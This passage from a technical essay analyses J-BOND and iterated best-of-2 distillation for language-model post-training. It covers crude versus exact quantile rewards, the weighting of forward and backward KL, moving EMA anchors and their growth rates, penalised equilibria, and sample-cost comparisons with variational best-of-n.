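The resulting policy beats the anchor 67.6% of the time, a win rate equivalent to best-of-2.09, compared with 66.7% for exact best-of-2. Its KL from the anchor is 0.209 nats instead of 0.193. The crude reward moves the policy slightly further from the anchor than the exact reward does because it rises more steeply than log u in the middle of the ranking, from about the 0.24 to the 0.76 quantile.

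The crude policy comes closer than exact best-of-2 to the highest win rate possible at its KL. The policy with the highest win rate for a given KL takes u itself as the reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) calls this the win-rate reward. At 0.209 nats, that policy wins about 68.3% of the time, and the crude policy falls 0.6 percentage points short. Exact best-of-2 falls 0.9 points short of the optimum at its own KL.

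The largest difference is at the bottom of the ranking. Exact best-of-2 returns one of the anchor's worst 1% of answers once in 10,000 draws, since both samples have to be that bad. The crude policy returns one about once in 800. Once a response loses to nearly every anchor sample, its expected reward barely falls as it gets worse. An answer at the 0.001 quantile, perhaps a dangerous one, gets nearly the same expected reward as an answer at the 0.01 quantile, while log u separates them by 2.3. The crude version therefore discourages bad answers less strongly than the log-quantile reward does.

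The expected reward is almost flat among the best responses. A response at the 0.95 quantile loses to both anchor samples once in 400 draws, and one at the 0.99 quantile once in 10,000. Even so, the policy trained on the crude reward and the exact best-of-2 policy both give an answer from the anchor's top 10% about 19% of the time. The gap between them grows over repeated rounds, because the crude reward multiplies the probability of the very best responses by 1.91 per round instead of 2. After ten rounds, that probability has grown by a factor of about 660, compared with 1,024 for exact best-of-2.

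The forward-KL term narrows these gaps because it trains on real best-of-2 winners, so its target is the exact best-of-2 distribution. At β = 0.5 and γ = 0, the optimum of the combined loss lies between the two columns of factors. The factor for the very worst responses is about 0.04, compared with 0.12 under the crude reward alone and 0 under exact best-of-2. The factor for the very best is about 1.96.

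The substitution works much less well for large n. Sessa and colleagues used the same crude reward when they compared J-BOND with the variational method of Amini and colleagues, which minimises only the backward KL and needs a fixed n in advance. Estimating the proper reward for that method takes many samples per prompt, which was not feasible in their online setup. They ran the variational method on Gemma 7B with n between 4 and 512 and found that J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL. They attribute this to J-BOND's iteration and its use of both divergences. But with a penalty of 1/(n − 1), the crude reward's target is proportional to 16^(−(n−1)(1−u)²), which is weaker than best-of-n when n is large. At n = 512 this target beats the reference policy about 98.5% of the time, the same as best-of-66, while best-of-512 would win 99.8% of the time.

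A learned quantile model could avoid the crude reward. Sessa and colleagues trained a copy of the reference policy to predict the probability that a response scores at least as high as a random reference response, using one reference sample per prompt. On summarization with n = 8, BOND did about as well with these predictions as with the 16-sample counts. That test used a fixed reference policy, but in J-BOND the predictor would have to keep up with an anchor that changes at every step. It would also be another language model to train and store.

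### Testing the weight β

The first test of β was on XSum, a dataset of news articles with short summaries. The reference policy was a fine-tuned T5 model, and the reward model, also a T5, scored whether the summary followed from the article. Sessa and colleagues ran BOND with a fixed target at n = 4, 8 and 16, each with β = 0, 0.5 and 1. At every n, β = 0.5 reduced both the forward and backward KL, while training on either one alone did little to reduce the other. It also raised the average log quantile about as much as training on the backward KL alone, and more than training on the forward KL alone.

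The second test used J-BOND itself on Gemma 7B, with β = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. All three mixtures gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than either extreme, and β = 0.5 gave the best. The July 2024 version of the paper used β = 0.5 for Gemma without reporting alternatives, and the ICLR version added this comparison.

A difference between the two tests complicates the case against β = 1. The backward-KL term used quantiles estimated from 16 samples on XSum but the crude reward on Gemma, so the Gemma run with β = 1 had no exact best-of-2 signal. Its weaker result could come from the direction of the divergence, the crude reward, or both. Separating these causes would take a Gemma run at β = 1 with well-estimated quantiles. Both tests also measured success with the reward model used in training, so they do not establish which β gives the highest true reward.

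Work outside language models supports the reason for mixing the forward and backward KL. *Jeffreys Flow* (2026), which trains neural networks to sample rare states of physical systems, finds that the backward KL alone can miss whole groups of states and that the forward KL alone cannot produce samples better than its training data. Similarly, J-BOND computes the forward term only on answers sampled from the anchor, and the backward term on answers sampled from the policy.

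An even mix is not always best, though. *B-OPSD* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics by self-distillation and compared three divergences. On problems from the AIME 2024 competition, its strongest variant averaged 57.5% with the forward KL, 54.2% with the backward KL and 52.9% with an even Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a different mixture from the Jeffreys divergence, and the targets came from the model itself instead of from best-of-2. Still, the result is a reason to test β = 0.5 again in other settings, since it was chosen with one 7-billion-parameter model and one reward model.

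## The moving anchor and the missing fixed reference

J-BOND uses the reference policy only to initialize the policy and the anchor. After that, every comparison and penalty in the update involves the anchor, which follows the policy. Standard RLHF keeps the reference policy in its objective throughout training, so λ determines how far the policy can move from it. In J-BOND, the anchor's movement determines how fast the policy moves away from the reference and whether it stops.

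### Fixed, replaced and averaged anchors

If the anchor never moves, it remains the reference policy, and training approaches best-of-n of that policy for the developer's chosen n and goes no further. Sessa and colleagues observed this on the XSum summarization task, where the reward levelled off in runs with n = 4, 8 and 16, earliest for the smallest n.

The developer can instead keep the anchor unchanged for k steps and then replace it with a copy of the current policy. In the same XSum experiment, Sessa and colleagues replaced the anchor every 1,000 steps and distilled either its best-of-2 or its best-of-4 distribution, with β = 0.5. The reward and the average log quantile improved throughout, faster with best-of-4. At any given KL, though, the log quantiles were essentially the same as with a fixed reference. On this task, the moving anchor removed the need to choose n in advance but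 did not improve the trade-off between log quantile and KL.

J-BOND moves the anchor a fraction η of the way to the policy after every step, so the anchor is an exponential moving average (EMA) of all the policies so far. The newest policy's share of this average is η, the previous one's is η(1 − η), and so on back to the reference policy, whose share is (1 − η)ᵗ after t steps. At η = 0.02, the reference policy's share is 36% after 50 steps, 13% after 100, and less than 0.005% after 500. Setting η = 0 keeps the anchor fixed, and setting η = 1 replaces it with the current policy at every step.

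### Growth when the policy keeps up

The BOND paper gives no growth rate for the EMA anchor, but one follows from two idealised assumptions. The first is that the policy matches best-of-2 of the current anchor at every step. The second is that averaging weights has the same effect as a geometric mixture, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its anchor probability to the power 1 − η times its policy probability to the power η.

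With continuous rewards, an anchor with effective n gives a response at reference quantile u a density proportional to uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-2 of that anchor has a density proportional to u²ⁿ⁻¹. A geometric mixture averages the exponents:

(1 − η)(n − 1) + η(2n − 1) = (1 + η)n − 1.

The new anchor is therefore best-of-(1 + η)n, so its effective n grows by a factor of 1 + η per step. The table compares this growth with that of an anchor replaced every 50 steps by a perfectly trained policy.

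| Step | Anchor's effective n, replaced every 50 steps | Anchor's effective n, EMA with η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2.69 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 200 | 16 | 52 |
| 350 | 128 | 1,023 |
| 500 | 1,024 | about 20,000 |

The EMA anchor grows faster because each small improvement starts compounding immediately, whereas an anchor replaced periodically doesn't reflect the policy's progress until the end of each period. To match a doubling every 50 steps, η would have to be about 0.014.

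If n grows exponentially, the KL from the reference should rise linearly, because it is close to log n − 1 for large n. At η = 0.02, the rise should be about 0.02 nats per step. Sessa and colleagues report a stable, linear increase in KL for J-BOND on Gemma 7B at this setting. That fits exponential growth in n but doesn't prove it, since random changes to the weights would also produce a roughly linear rise.

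### How real training departs from the ideal

Averaging two models' weights gives a geometric mixture only if log-probabilities change linearly as the weights move from one model to the other. This is a reasonable approximation for models that are close together, but best-of-2 is far from its anchor on the worst responses, where the log-probability ratio between them goes to minus infinity. A language model also normalizes its probabilities at every token, while the derivation normalizes the mixture once over whole responses. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) partly attributes the success of EMA anchors to earlier findings that networks with a common starting point can often be joined by a straight line in weight space without losing performance. These findings support the idea that an averaged model works well, but they don't establish that its probabilities follow the geometric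 mixture formula.

The assumption that the policy keeps up is further from reality. J-BOND takes one small gradient step per batch of 128 prompts, and nobody would expect that step to complete a distillation. A simple way to model the delay is to let the policy close a fraction κ of its remaining gap at each step. Write a for the anchor's effective n and p for the policy's. The policy's target is 2a, so per step

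a rises by η(p − a), and p rises by κ(2a − p).

After an initial phase, both grow at a common rate g. For small rates this requires (g + η)a = ηp and (g + κ)p = 2κa. Multiplying the two conditions and cancelling a and p gives

g² + (κ + η)g − κη = 0.

The positive solution g is always below both κ and η, so the slower of the two limits g. If η is ten times κ, g is about 84% of κ, and speeding up the anchor further can add at most the remaining 16% of κ. If κ and η are equal, g is 41% of either.

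An anchor that is replaced periodically is easier to analyse. The policy equals the anchor at the start of each period, and after k steps its effective n is 2 − exp(−κk) times the anchor's. The next table uses η = 0.02 and k = 50.

| Policy's catch-up rate κ | Growth over 50 steps, EMA anchor | Growth over 50 steps, replaced anchor | Policy relative to the EMA anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 2.69 | 2.00 | best-of-2 |
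| 0.2 | 2.33 | 2.00 | best-of-1.84 |
| 0.02 | 1.51 | 1.63 | best-of-1.41 |
| 0.002 | 1.09 | 1.10 | best-of-1.08 |

Growth is faster with the EMA anchor when the policy moves all the way to its target at each step, because the EMA compounds at every step. When the policy moves slowly, the anchor's age matters more, and growth is faster with an anchor replaced every 50 steps. That anchor is only about 25 steps old on average, while an EMA with η = 0.02 averages over policies that are 49 steps old on average. The two grow equally fast at κ of about 0.07.

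The last column shows that a slow policy stays only slightly ahead of its anchor throughout the run, even though J-BOND's target is always best-of-2. Estimating the effective n from the number of steps and the ideal rate would therefore give far too high a value. At κ = 0.002, 500 steps multiply the effective n by about 2.3 instead of 20,000.

### The anchor ablations on Gemma

Sessa and colleagues compared the two moving anchors on Gemma 7B with γ = 0. One run used an EMA anchor with η = 0.02, and the other replaced the anchor every 50 steps. The reward rose along the same curve in both runs, but the KL from the reference rose significantly less with the EMA anchor.

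They call the equal rewards unsurprising, since η = 0.02 roughly corresponds to a period of 50 steps. The ideal growth rates would put the EMA run well ahead, but the difference mostly disappears when the policy lags. For any κ below about 0.07, the growth factors over 50 steps differ by less than 8%. Reward curves are also poor for comparing values of n, because most of the reward comes from the first few doublings.

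The difference in KL is harder to explain within the ideal model, where the effective n fixes both the reward and the KL. The run with the replaced anchor must have changed in ways that did not increase its reward. Sessa and colleagues attribute the benefit of the EMA to lower variance. A copy of the policy includes the noise that the latest batches added to its weights, and training then uses that copy as the anchor for the next 50 steps. If the noise in the policy's weights were independent from one step to the next, an EMA with η = 0.02 would retain only η/(2 − η), or about 1%, of its variance. Gradient noise accumulates over steps, so the true reduction must be smaller.

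This compares only two runs, at one pair of settings. Replacing the anchor at a different interval, or adding a penalty to that run, might have closed some of the gap. The comparison also measures reward with the same reward model that training optimised against.

The other ablations used Gemma 2B. With γ = 0, Sessa and colleagues tried η = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and found that the reward rose faster with larger η. In the ideal model, the anchor's effective n would double every 70, 14 and 7 steps respectively. These differences shrink when the policy lags behind its target. At κ = 0.02, the doubling times would be about 123, 57 and 47 steps, so a tenfold increase in η would speed up training by a factor of 2.6. The plot for these three runs shows only the reward, so we can't tell from it whether a faster anchor increases KL more for the same reward. In discussing related methods, Sessa and colleagues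 warn that moving the anchor too slowly limits optimisation and moving it too fast hurts stability.

They then fixed η at 0.05 and varied the extra penalty, with γ = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. A larger γ slowed the policy's departure from the reference and improved the trade-off between reward and KL.

### Why γ slows the policy but sets no limit

Consider the backward-KL term alone, with an exact log-quantile reward. Together with the extra penalty, the loss is, up to a constant,

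(β + γ) · KL(policy ‖ anchor) − β · average of log u,

where u is the quantile relative to the anchor. The tilting formula from the previous section gives the optimum, in which each anchor probability gets a factor proportional to u to the power β/(β + γ). This is best-of-(1 + β/(β + γ)) of the anchor, in place of best-of-2. The table works this out for β = 0.5 and the four values of γ in the Gemma 2B ablation, again assuming that the policy keeps up.

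| γ | Factor per round | Rounds to an effective n of about 1,000 | Steps to 1,024 with an EMA anchor, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 17 | 281 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 24 | 419 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 38 | 697 |

The forward-KL term still pulls towards the full best-of-2 target, so J-BOND's actual factors should be somewhat larger. For any γ, the factor stays above 1, so the effective n keeps growing. The penalty never accumulates, because the anchor catches up with the policy and the distance between them shrinks again. Raising γ from 0 to 2 makes a run take about five times as long to reach the same effective n.

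In this model γ affects only speed, so it cannot explain the better trade-off between reward and KL. The improvement must come from something the model leaves out, perhaps less noise in smaller steps, as with the EMA.

Zhang and Ba get a similar result by analysing the weights directly, for ordinary policy gradients with a KL penalty towards an EMA copy of the policy. They track the gap between the policy's weights and the anchor's, assuming that the push from the reward and the local curvature of the KL change very slowly. Let h be the learning rate times the penalty strength times the curvature in some direction of weight space. Each step multiplies the old gap by 1 − η − h and adds a new push from the reward. (Zhang and Ba use η for the fraction of the anchor kept at each step, so their η = 0.99 is η = 0.01 here.) The gap settles smoothly if h is at most 1 − η, oscillates but still settles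 if h is between 1 − η and 2 − η, and grows without bound above that. At η = 0.02, the thresholds are 0.98 and 1.98.

Their formula also implies that, once the gap has settled, the policy moves at η/(η + h) times its speed without a penalty. With a fixed anchor, η is zero, so the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward. With η = 0.02, the policy moves at half its unpenalized speed when h = 0.02 and at 9% of it when h = 0.2, but it keeps moving as long as the reward keeps pushing it.

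### Where the process ends

Theorem 1 of *Faster WIND* describes the limit. Yang and colleagues study a general version of iterated best-of-n in which the next policy is a geometric mixture of the current policy's best-of-n distribution, the current policy itself, and the reference policy. Leaving out the last two gives plain iterated best-of-n.

Plain repetition converges to the highest-scoring response. If several responses tie for the top score, they keep their relative frequencies from the reference policy. This follows from the composition rule, because any response below the top has a quantile under 1, and raising that quantile to ever higher powers drives it to zero. In the toy policy with four sleep answers, the share of the long plan reaches 99.99% after five rounds.

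J-BOND's idealised EMA anchor mixes best-of-2 with the current anchor but not with the reference. The theorem doesn't explicitly cover this case, but the same argument applies. Each step multiplies the odds of a top response against any lower one by a factor above 1. That factor doesn't shrink as the top response becomes more likely, so the odds grow without limit.

With finitely many responses, the effective n can go to infinity while the KL rises no higher than log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of the top response. For the toy policy, this ceiling is log 4, or 1.39 nats. For a hundred-token answer with a probability of two in ten billion, it is about 22 nats, which ideal training at η = 0.02 would take nearly 1,200 steps to approach. Developers will therefore probably stop real runs on long answers before the KL reaches this ceiling, so we can learn little from the limit theorem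 about the model they would release. The theorem's practical implication is that nothing in the rule favours stopping at any earlier point, including the point where the true reward is highest.

### What a penalty towards the reference would change

When the mixture does include the reference policy, the process settles at an equilibrium that depends on a penalty strength λ. Yang and colleagues describe it as a game between two players. Each chooses a policy and tries to maximise

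average log probability of scoring at least as high as the opponent − λ · KL(own policy ‖ reference policy).

The limit is a policy that is a best reply to itself, so two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing policy alone. For n = 2 and a step size s of at most 1, the mixture weights are s/(1 + λs) for best-of-2, (1 − s)/(1 + λs) for the current policy, and λs/(1 + λs) for the reference.

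At the equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times vᐟ raised to 1/λ, where vᐟ is its quantile among the equilibrium policy's own responses. (The paper's final statement of this condition lost the exponent in print, but the line from which it follows has it.) Yang and colleagues do not work out what this means for the effective n. With continuous rewards it takes two lines. If the equilibrium has effective n, the quantile among its own responses is uⁿ, so the condition says that uⁿ⁻¹ and u to the power n/λ are the same function:

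n − 1 = n/λ, and therefore n = λ/(λ − 1).

This is finite and positive only if λ is greater than 1. A penalty of 2 holds the policy at best-of-2, 1.5 at best-of-3, 1.1 at best-of-11 and 1.01 at best-of-101. At λ = 1 the effective n grows by a constant amount per step, and below 1 it grows exponentially, by a factor per step that approaches (1 + s)/(1 + λs).

The threshold arises because the comparison moves. Against a fixed reference, the log-quantile reward with penalty λ gives best-of-(1 + 1/λ), which is finite for every positive λ. When the policy competes against itself, the reward for a given improvement in reference quantile becomes n times as large, so the pull upwards grows along with the penalty's pull back. The result can be written as 1 + 1/λ + 1/λ² + …, a sum that converges only for λ above 1. (This λ applies to a log-quantile reward, so it isn't comparable with the 0.005 or 0.01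 that Meta used with raw scores.)

A developer could add such a penalty to J-BOND, with λ measured relative to β. In the ideal backward-KL model, the equilibrium effective n would then be λ/(λ − 1) for any γ, because the γ penalty is zero once the policy and the anchor coincide. But λ would be hard to set for large n. An effective n of 1,024 requires λ = 1.00098, and lowering λ by 0.1% removes the limit. A small error in the quantile reward would matter as much. For large n, stopping after a chosen number of steps looks more manageable, though the penalty could work for single-digit n.

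### Finitely many responses

The threshold at λ = 1 is less sharp when there are only a few possible responses. An equilibrium then exists for every positive λ, because the policy can't move past the top response. In the toy policy, λ = 2 leads to shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, close to the 6%, 19%, 31% and 44% of best-of-2. Another round of best-of-2 would multiply these equilibrium shares by 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. At λ = 2, the shares should be proportional to the square roots of these factors, and both are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4. For any λ of 1 or less, the toy policy eventually gives the long plan every time, as it would with no penalty.

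A weak penalty can still hold when the best response is rare and the others are tied. Suppose 1% of reference responses pass a test and the rest fail, with λ = 0.5. The pass rate then rises to only 4% and stays there. Failing responses almost always meet other failing responses, so competition puts little pressure on them, while the reference keeps pulling the pass rate down. If more than one in nine reference responses passed, the same penalty would give way and the pass rate would go to 100%. (These figures use the exact best-of-2 probabilities. The proof by Yang and colleagues uses the multiplier for continuous rewards, which shifts the numbers in small examples.)

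Developers can also bring back the reference through the training data. Suppose each round trains on best-of-2 winners from the current policy, with a share ε of them replaced by unselected reference responses. If F(u) is again the probability of a quantile of u or less, each round turns F into (1 − ε)F² + εu. The fixed point also has a threshold, at ε = 0.5, where the final policy beats the reference two times in three, the same win rate as best-of-2. With any smaller share, a fraction (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) of all responses concentrates at the very top of the ranking, which is 89% for ε = 0.1. The rest stay spread out, which preserves some variety. The worst responses keep at least a share ε of their original frequency, whereas the geometric mixture drives them towards zero.

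### The bandit test

Yang and colleagues checked their theory without a language model, on a contextual bandit, where a policy sees one of several situations and picks an action. The bandit had 20 situations with 100 actions each. They drew every reward from a standard normal distribution and used a uniform reference policy.

The first run left out the reference penalty. Iterated best-of-n and WIND, the authors' faster algorithm, both converged to the predicted limit, with WIND slightly ahead. WIND solves a related game in which players maximise the probability of winning instead of its logarithm. The authors then added the penalty and ran both algorithms for 5,000 iterations with a step size of 1, varying λ from 0.01 to 0.1. The two final policies were very close for small λ, and the distance between them vanished quickly as λ approached zero.

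The two policies agree more closely than the theorem guarantees. The theorem bounds the sum of absolute differences between their probabilities. That sum can never exceed 2, but for 100 equally likely actions and λ = 0.01, the bound is about 308.

However, all the tested values of λ are far below 1. At these values, with a uniform reference policy, iterated best-of-n ends on the single best action, just as it does with no penalty. The bandit therefore confirms the limit and the link between the two games only where the penalty doesn't change the final policy. It doesn't test λ above 1, where the penalty would keep the policy at a moderate effective n. The bandit's 100 equally likely actions also don't resemble the space of long answers, where the best response may have a reference probability of one in billions and the two games can end with very different policies.

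The difference between the games is largest with continuous rewards. In the plain win-probability game, the reward lies between 0 and 1, so no response can become more than exp(1/λ) times as likely as under the reference. The equilibrium is therefore a finite distance from the reference for every positive λ. Solving the same kind of fixed-point equation for λ = 0.1 gives a KL of 2.7 nats, about that of best-of-40, whereas the logarithmic game has no finite equilibrium. Dropping the logarithm makes the reference penalty much easier to use, but puts less weight on avoiding the very worst responses.

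### Moving references in other methods

Slowly updated copies of a network were in use before language-model alignment. Deep Q-learning, which trained agents to play video games, uses such a copy to keep its learning targets stable. Alignment methods differ in what the moving copy does and whether it replaces the fixed reference.

Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the fixed reference. As Yang and colleagues describe it, each update starts from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, with a weight of sλ on the reference, and raises the probability of responses that are likely to beat a sample from that mixture. The opponent improves with the policy but always includes the reference, so Nash-MD solves the win-probability game with a penalty, which has a finite equilibrium. WIND is designed to reach the same equilibrium with a faster guaranteed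 rate of convergence and without storing the mixed policy.

TR-DPO and WARP, both from 2024, are closer to J-BOND because they also regularise towards an EMA of the policy. TR-DPO builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. WARP trains several policies and averages their weights, and Sessa and colleagues cite its stability results as consistent with their own. In these methods, the anchor only sets the point from which the penalty is measured, while the preference data or the reward model determines the direction of training. J-BOND's anchor also supplies the two competing samples, so moving it both relaxes the penalty and raises the standard a new answer has to meet.

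Zhang and Ba more recently found evidence that a moving reference can help outside chat. They added an EMA anchor to GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning models, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 31.2% with GRPO and 34.8% with the EMA anchor. Computing the KL differently, using the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, raised accuracy further to 42.3%, so most of the total gain came from the KL estimate.

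They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and report a rise from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench. The paper attributes this gain to the EMA anchor in one passage and to the two changes together in the abstract, so the search task is the cleaner test. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, which suggests that the moving anchor did not raise accuracy by making the answers less varied.

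Their best anchor moved far more slowly than J-BOND's. With the improved KL estimate, it moved 1% of the way to the policy once every 10 steps, or about 0.1% per step, compared with 2% per step in J-BOND's main Gemma 7B runs. The right speed evidently depends on the task and on what the anchor is used for. An anchor used only for regularisation can lag behind the policy, but in J-BOND a lagging anchor gives the policy weaker samples to beat, which slows the whole process.

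Zhang and Ba also report that WARP reached only 10.6% on the search task, far below plain GRPO. They blame its penalty, which uses the log-probability ratio of the whole response and so penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it. This adds up over long chains of reasoning, so they recommend penalizing each token only for its own divergence. The comparison does not isolate the penalty, because WARP differs from their method in other respects as well. But J-BOND's return also subtracts the whole-response ratio, so the same problem could arise there. The BOND experiments do not test this, since they cover summaries and conversational answers, not long reasoning traces. Adopting the per-token penalty would have a drawback for J-BOND, because the whole-response ratio, with a coefficient of exactly 1, makes best-of-2 the optimum of the backward term.

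## Samples needed: repeated best-of-2 against one large n

J-BOND generates three responses per prompt at each step. Distilling best-of-n directly takes n reference responses for each response the policy imitates, plus one from the policy for the backward KL. The same n responses can also be used to estimate the quantile of the policy's response. If a developer draws a separate set of 16 for that estimate, the number used per prompt in the XSum runs, the total rises from n + 1 to n + 17.

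Sessa and colleagues focus on the number of samples because they consider sampling the main bottleneck of online RLHF. A language model generates a response one token at a time, but it can process a finished response in a single pass.

### A worked count

Suppose the target is an effective n of 1,024, with batches of 128 prompts and 50 steps per round. Ten rounds of J-BOND then take 500 steps and generate 192,000 responses. Fifty steps of direct distillation generate 1,025 responses for each of 6,400 prompts, or 6.56 million in total, 34 times as many. The BOND paper doesn't contain this calculation. The table follows from the counts above and the doubling rule, and it assumes that every round is complete.

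| Effective n | Rounds of best-of-2 | Generations, repeated best-of-2 | Generations, 50 direct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| 4 | 2 | 38,400 | 32,000 |
| 8 | 3 | 57,600 | 57,600 |
| 16 | 4 | 76,800 | 108,800 |
| 64 | 6 | 115,200 | 416,000 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 192,000 | 6,560,000 |

Repeated best-of-2 saves no samples for n up to 8, and at n = 4 it uses slightly more than direct best-of-n. Beyond n = 8 the savings grow quickly, because the number of samples grows linearly with n for the direct method but only logarithmically for the repeated one.

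The count does not show that two is the best number of samples per round. Five rounds of best-of-4 also reach best-of-1,024, and would need only 160,000 generations if each round took no more steps than a best-of-2 round. A best-of-4 round may well take more steps, since its target is 0.64 nats from the anchor instead of 0.19.

Either kind of distillation requires few generations compared with serving best-of-1,024 without distilling it, which would take about 192,000 generations for the first 188 answers.

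### Steps, incomplete rounds and stored samples

Assuming only 50 steps favors the direct run, because its policy has to move 5.93 nats from the reference in that time. If it needed 500 steps, like the repeated run, and drew new samples at each one, it would generate 65.6 million responses. However, the table leaves out gradient updates, and the repeated run makes ten times as many as a 50-step direct run. The two runs would use equal compute if training on one prompt took as much compute as generating about 110 responses.

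Incomplete rounds also reduce the saving. If each round multiplied the effective n by 1.5 instead of 2, reaching 1,024 would take about 17 rounds and 328,000 generations. With a factor of 1.1, it would take 73 rounds and 1.4 million generations. The repeated run would lose its advantage over the 50-step direct run only if each round raised the effective n by 2% or less, and a policy that learned that slowly would not finish the direct distillation in 50 steps either.

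The assumption that the direct run needs new reference samples at every step is the weakest one, because the run's reference policy never changes. A developer can generate and score the samples once, store them, and reuse them on every pass through the prompts. With 6,400 prompts and 1,024 stored samples each, a direct run of 500 steps needs 6.6 million generations instead of 65.6 million. J-BOND can't reuse samples this way, because samples from an old anchor are too weak once the anchor has moved. Generating the samples in advance also makes the work easier to spread over many machines, since it doesn't depend on the policy improving first.

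Variational best-of-n (vBoN), by Amini and colleagues, minimises only the backward KL, so it doesn't have to draw best-of-n winners to imitate. It needs only the quantile of each response that the policy produces, which it estimates from a stored set of reference samples. Because n is just a number in the formula, raising it from 10 to 100 requires no further generations. The need for n responses per imitated sample therefore comes from the forward KL.

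In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues stored 200 samples per prompt. The 6,400 prompts of the worked example would then require 1.28 million generations, still more than six times the J-BOND total. But the stored samples can be reused in any number of training runs, and Amini and colleagues point out that developers usually run training several times to compare settings. Each 500-step vBoN run adds 64,000 policy samples, while each J-BOND run adds 192,000, so the totals are equal after ten runs. J-BOND needs fewer runs to compare values of n, because a single run passes through every effective n as n increases, while vBoN needs a new run for each.

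Storage becomes impractical with very many prompts. Amini and colleagues used 5,000 in their sentiment experiment. Sessa and colleagues argue that estimating quantiles offline is prohibitive with millions of prompts. Drawing 200 samples for each of a million prompts would require 200 million generations before training began.

### The cost of estimating quantiles at large n

Repeated best-of-2 also saves samples because it can tolerate rougher estimates. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the best-of-n target is

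log reference probability + (n − 1) · log u,

so any error in log u grows by a factor of n − 1. With 16 reference samples, the estimated quantile of a response at u = 0.9 has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 16) = 0.075, or about 0.083 in log u. At n = 2 the log target has the same error of 0.083, and the target probability is typically off by 9%. At n = 64 the error is about 5.2, which puts the target probability off by a factor of about 190. A single sample can make an enormous difference. If the response beats 15 of the 16 samples instead of 14, its weight in the best-of-64 target rises 77-fold.

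Policy-gradient training averages over many such errors, so they alone don't make it fail. But a policy that has learned its target gives mostly top responses, and few reference samples score as high. By the counting argument used earlier to measure effective n, a policy at effective n beats all k reference samples with probability n/(n + k).

| n | Typical error in the log target at u = 0.9 | Share of best-of-n responses that beat all 16 samples |
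|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 64 | 5.2 | 80% |
| 1,024 | 85 | 98% |

A response that beats all 16 samples gets an estimated quantile of 1. At n = 1,024, nearly every response would get that estimate, so the estimate would not separate good responses from slightly better ones. Keeping the share of responses estimated at 1 to 50% takes n reference samples. When n is large, the number of samples vBoN needs therefore depends on n, although it can still store them.

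The comparison never becomes that lopsided in J-BOND. A third of the policy's responses lose to both anchor samples when the policy equals the anchor, and a sixth do when it has reached best-of-2 of the anchor. These shares are the same whether the effective n is 2 or 1,024, so two samples provide as much information late in training as at the start.

The errors of successive rounds do add up, but slowly. Consider iterated distillation with 16 anchor samples per prompt in each round, and a response that is typical of the final policy at n = 1,024. In the early rounds it is so near the top of the anchor's ranking that its quantile is almost certain, and most of the error comes from the last two rounds. If the errors are independent, the total standard error in the log target is about 0.27, from 160 samples in all. A direct estimate would need about 13,700 reference samples for the same precision.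 (This assumes exact distillation, and the error in log u instead of the noisier crude reward that J-BOND uses.)

The number of samples vBoN needs in practice is less clear. Amini and colleagues compared quantile estimates from smaller sets with estimates from 600 samples, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test detected a difference for 0.06% of the 5,000 prompts with 200 samples, and for none with 250. They conclude that estimates from 250 samples are identical to those from 600. But even with 5 samples, the test detected a difference for only 6.14% of prompts, barely above the 5% that a test at the usual threshold flags by chance. Five samples can't locate the 0.9 quantile, so the test was too weak to detect errors of that size reliably. It also gives a gap of 0.01 the same weight everywhere, although mistaking a quantile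 of 0.98 for 0.99 makes a response 2.7 times as likely under a best-of-100 target.

Their training results are better evidence. At n = 10, more samples generally gave higher rewards and win rates, but 32 samples remained competitive and took ten minutes to prepare on one A100 graphics processor. By the formula above, a best-of-10 policy beats all 32 samples only 24% of the time, so a small set should be enough here. For summarization at n = 100, they used 200 samples and fitted an exponential curve through the estimates. The curve can distinguish between responses that beat every stored sample, if the true distribution has roughly that shape.

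### Iterated and direct runs on XSum

Sessa and colleagues run iterated and direct distillation side by side only in the XSum experiment. The direct runs at n = 4, 8 and 16 levelled off, while the two iterated runs, whose anchor changed every 1,000 steps, kept improving along essentially the same curve of log quantile against KL.

The shared curve supports the composition rule over the range the experiment covers. The paper reports the results only in plots. The evaluations took place every 500 steps, according to the 2024 version by Sessa and colleagues.

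Sessa and colleagues also present the experiment as support for "reduced sample complexity", but it gives much weaker support for this claim. If the 16 quantile samples also supplied the best-of-n winners, every run, iterated or direct, needed 17 generations per prompt. If the winners came from separate samples, the iterated best-of-2 run needed 19 and the direct best-of-16 run 33. Even then, the iterated run might not have used fewer generations overall. With perfect rounds, it reaches an effective n of 16 after 4,000 steps, and the direct run would use fewer generations if it converged within about 2,300 steps. The large reductions in the worked example occur at values of n far above 16, where the paper has no direct run with well-estimated quantiles.

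The reward used in these runs is also somewhat uncertain. The XSum section in both versions of the paper gives the backward-KL reward as the estimated quantile itself, while the J-BOND section gives its logarithm. The missing logarithm may be a misprint. If it isn't, the target would change little, because log u and u − 1 are nearly equal for good responses. At n = 16, the backward term's target would win 93.3% of comparisons with the reference instead of 94.1%.

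### The comparison with vBoN on Gemma 7B

J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL than vBoN on Gemma 7B, in a comparison that included vBoN runs at n = 4, 8, 64, 128 and 512. Each vBoN run settled at a reward and KL that depended on its n.

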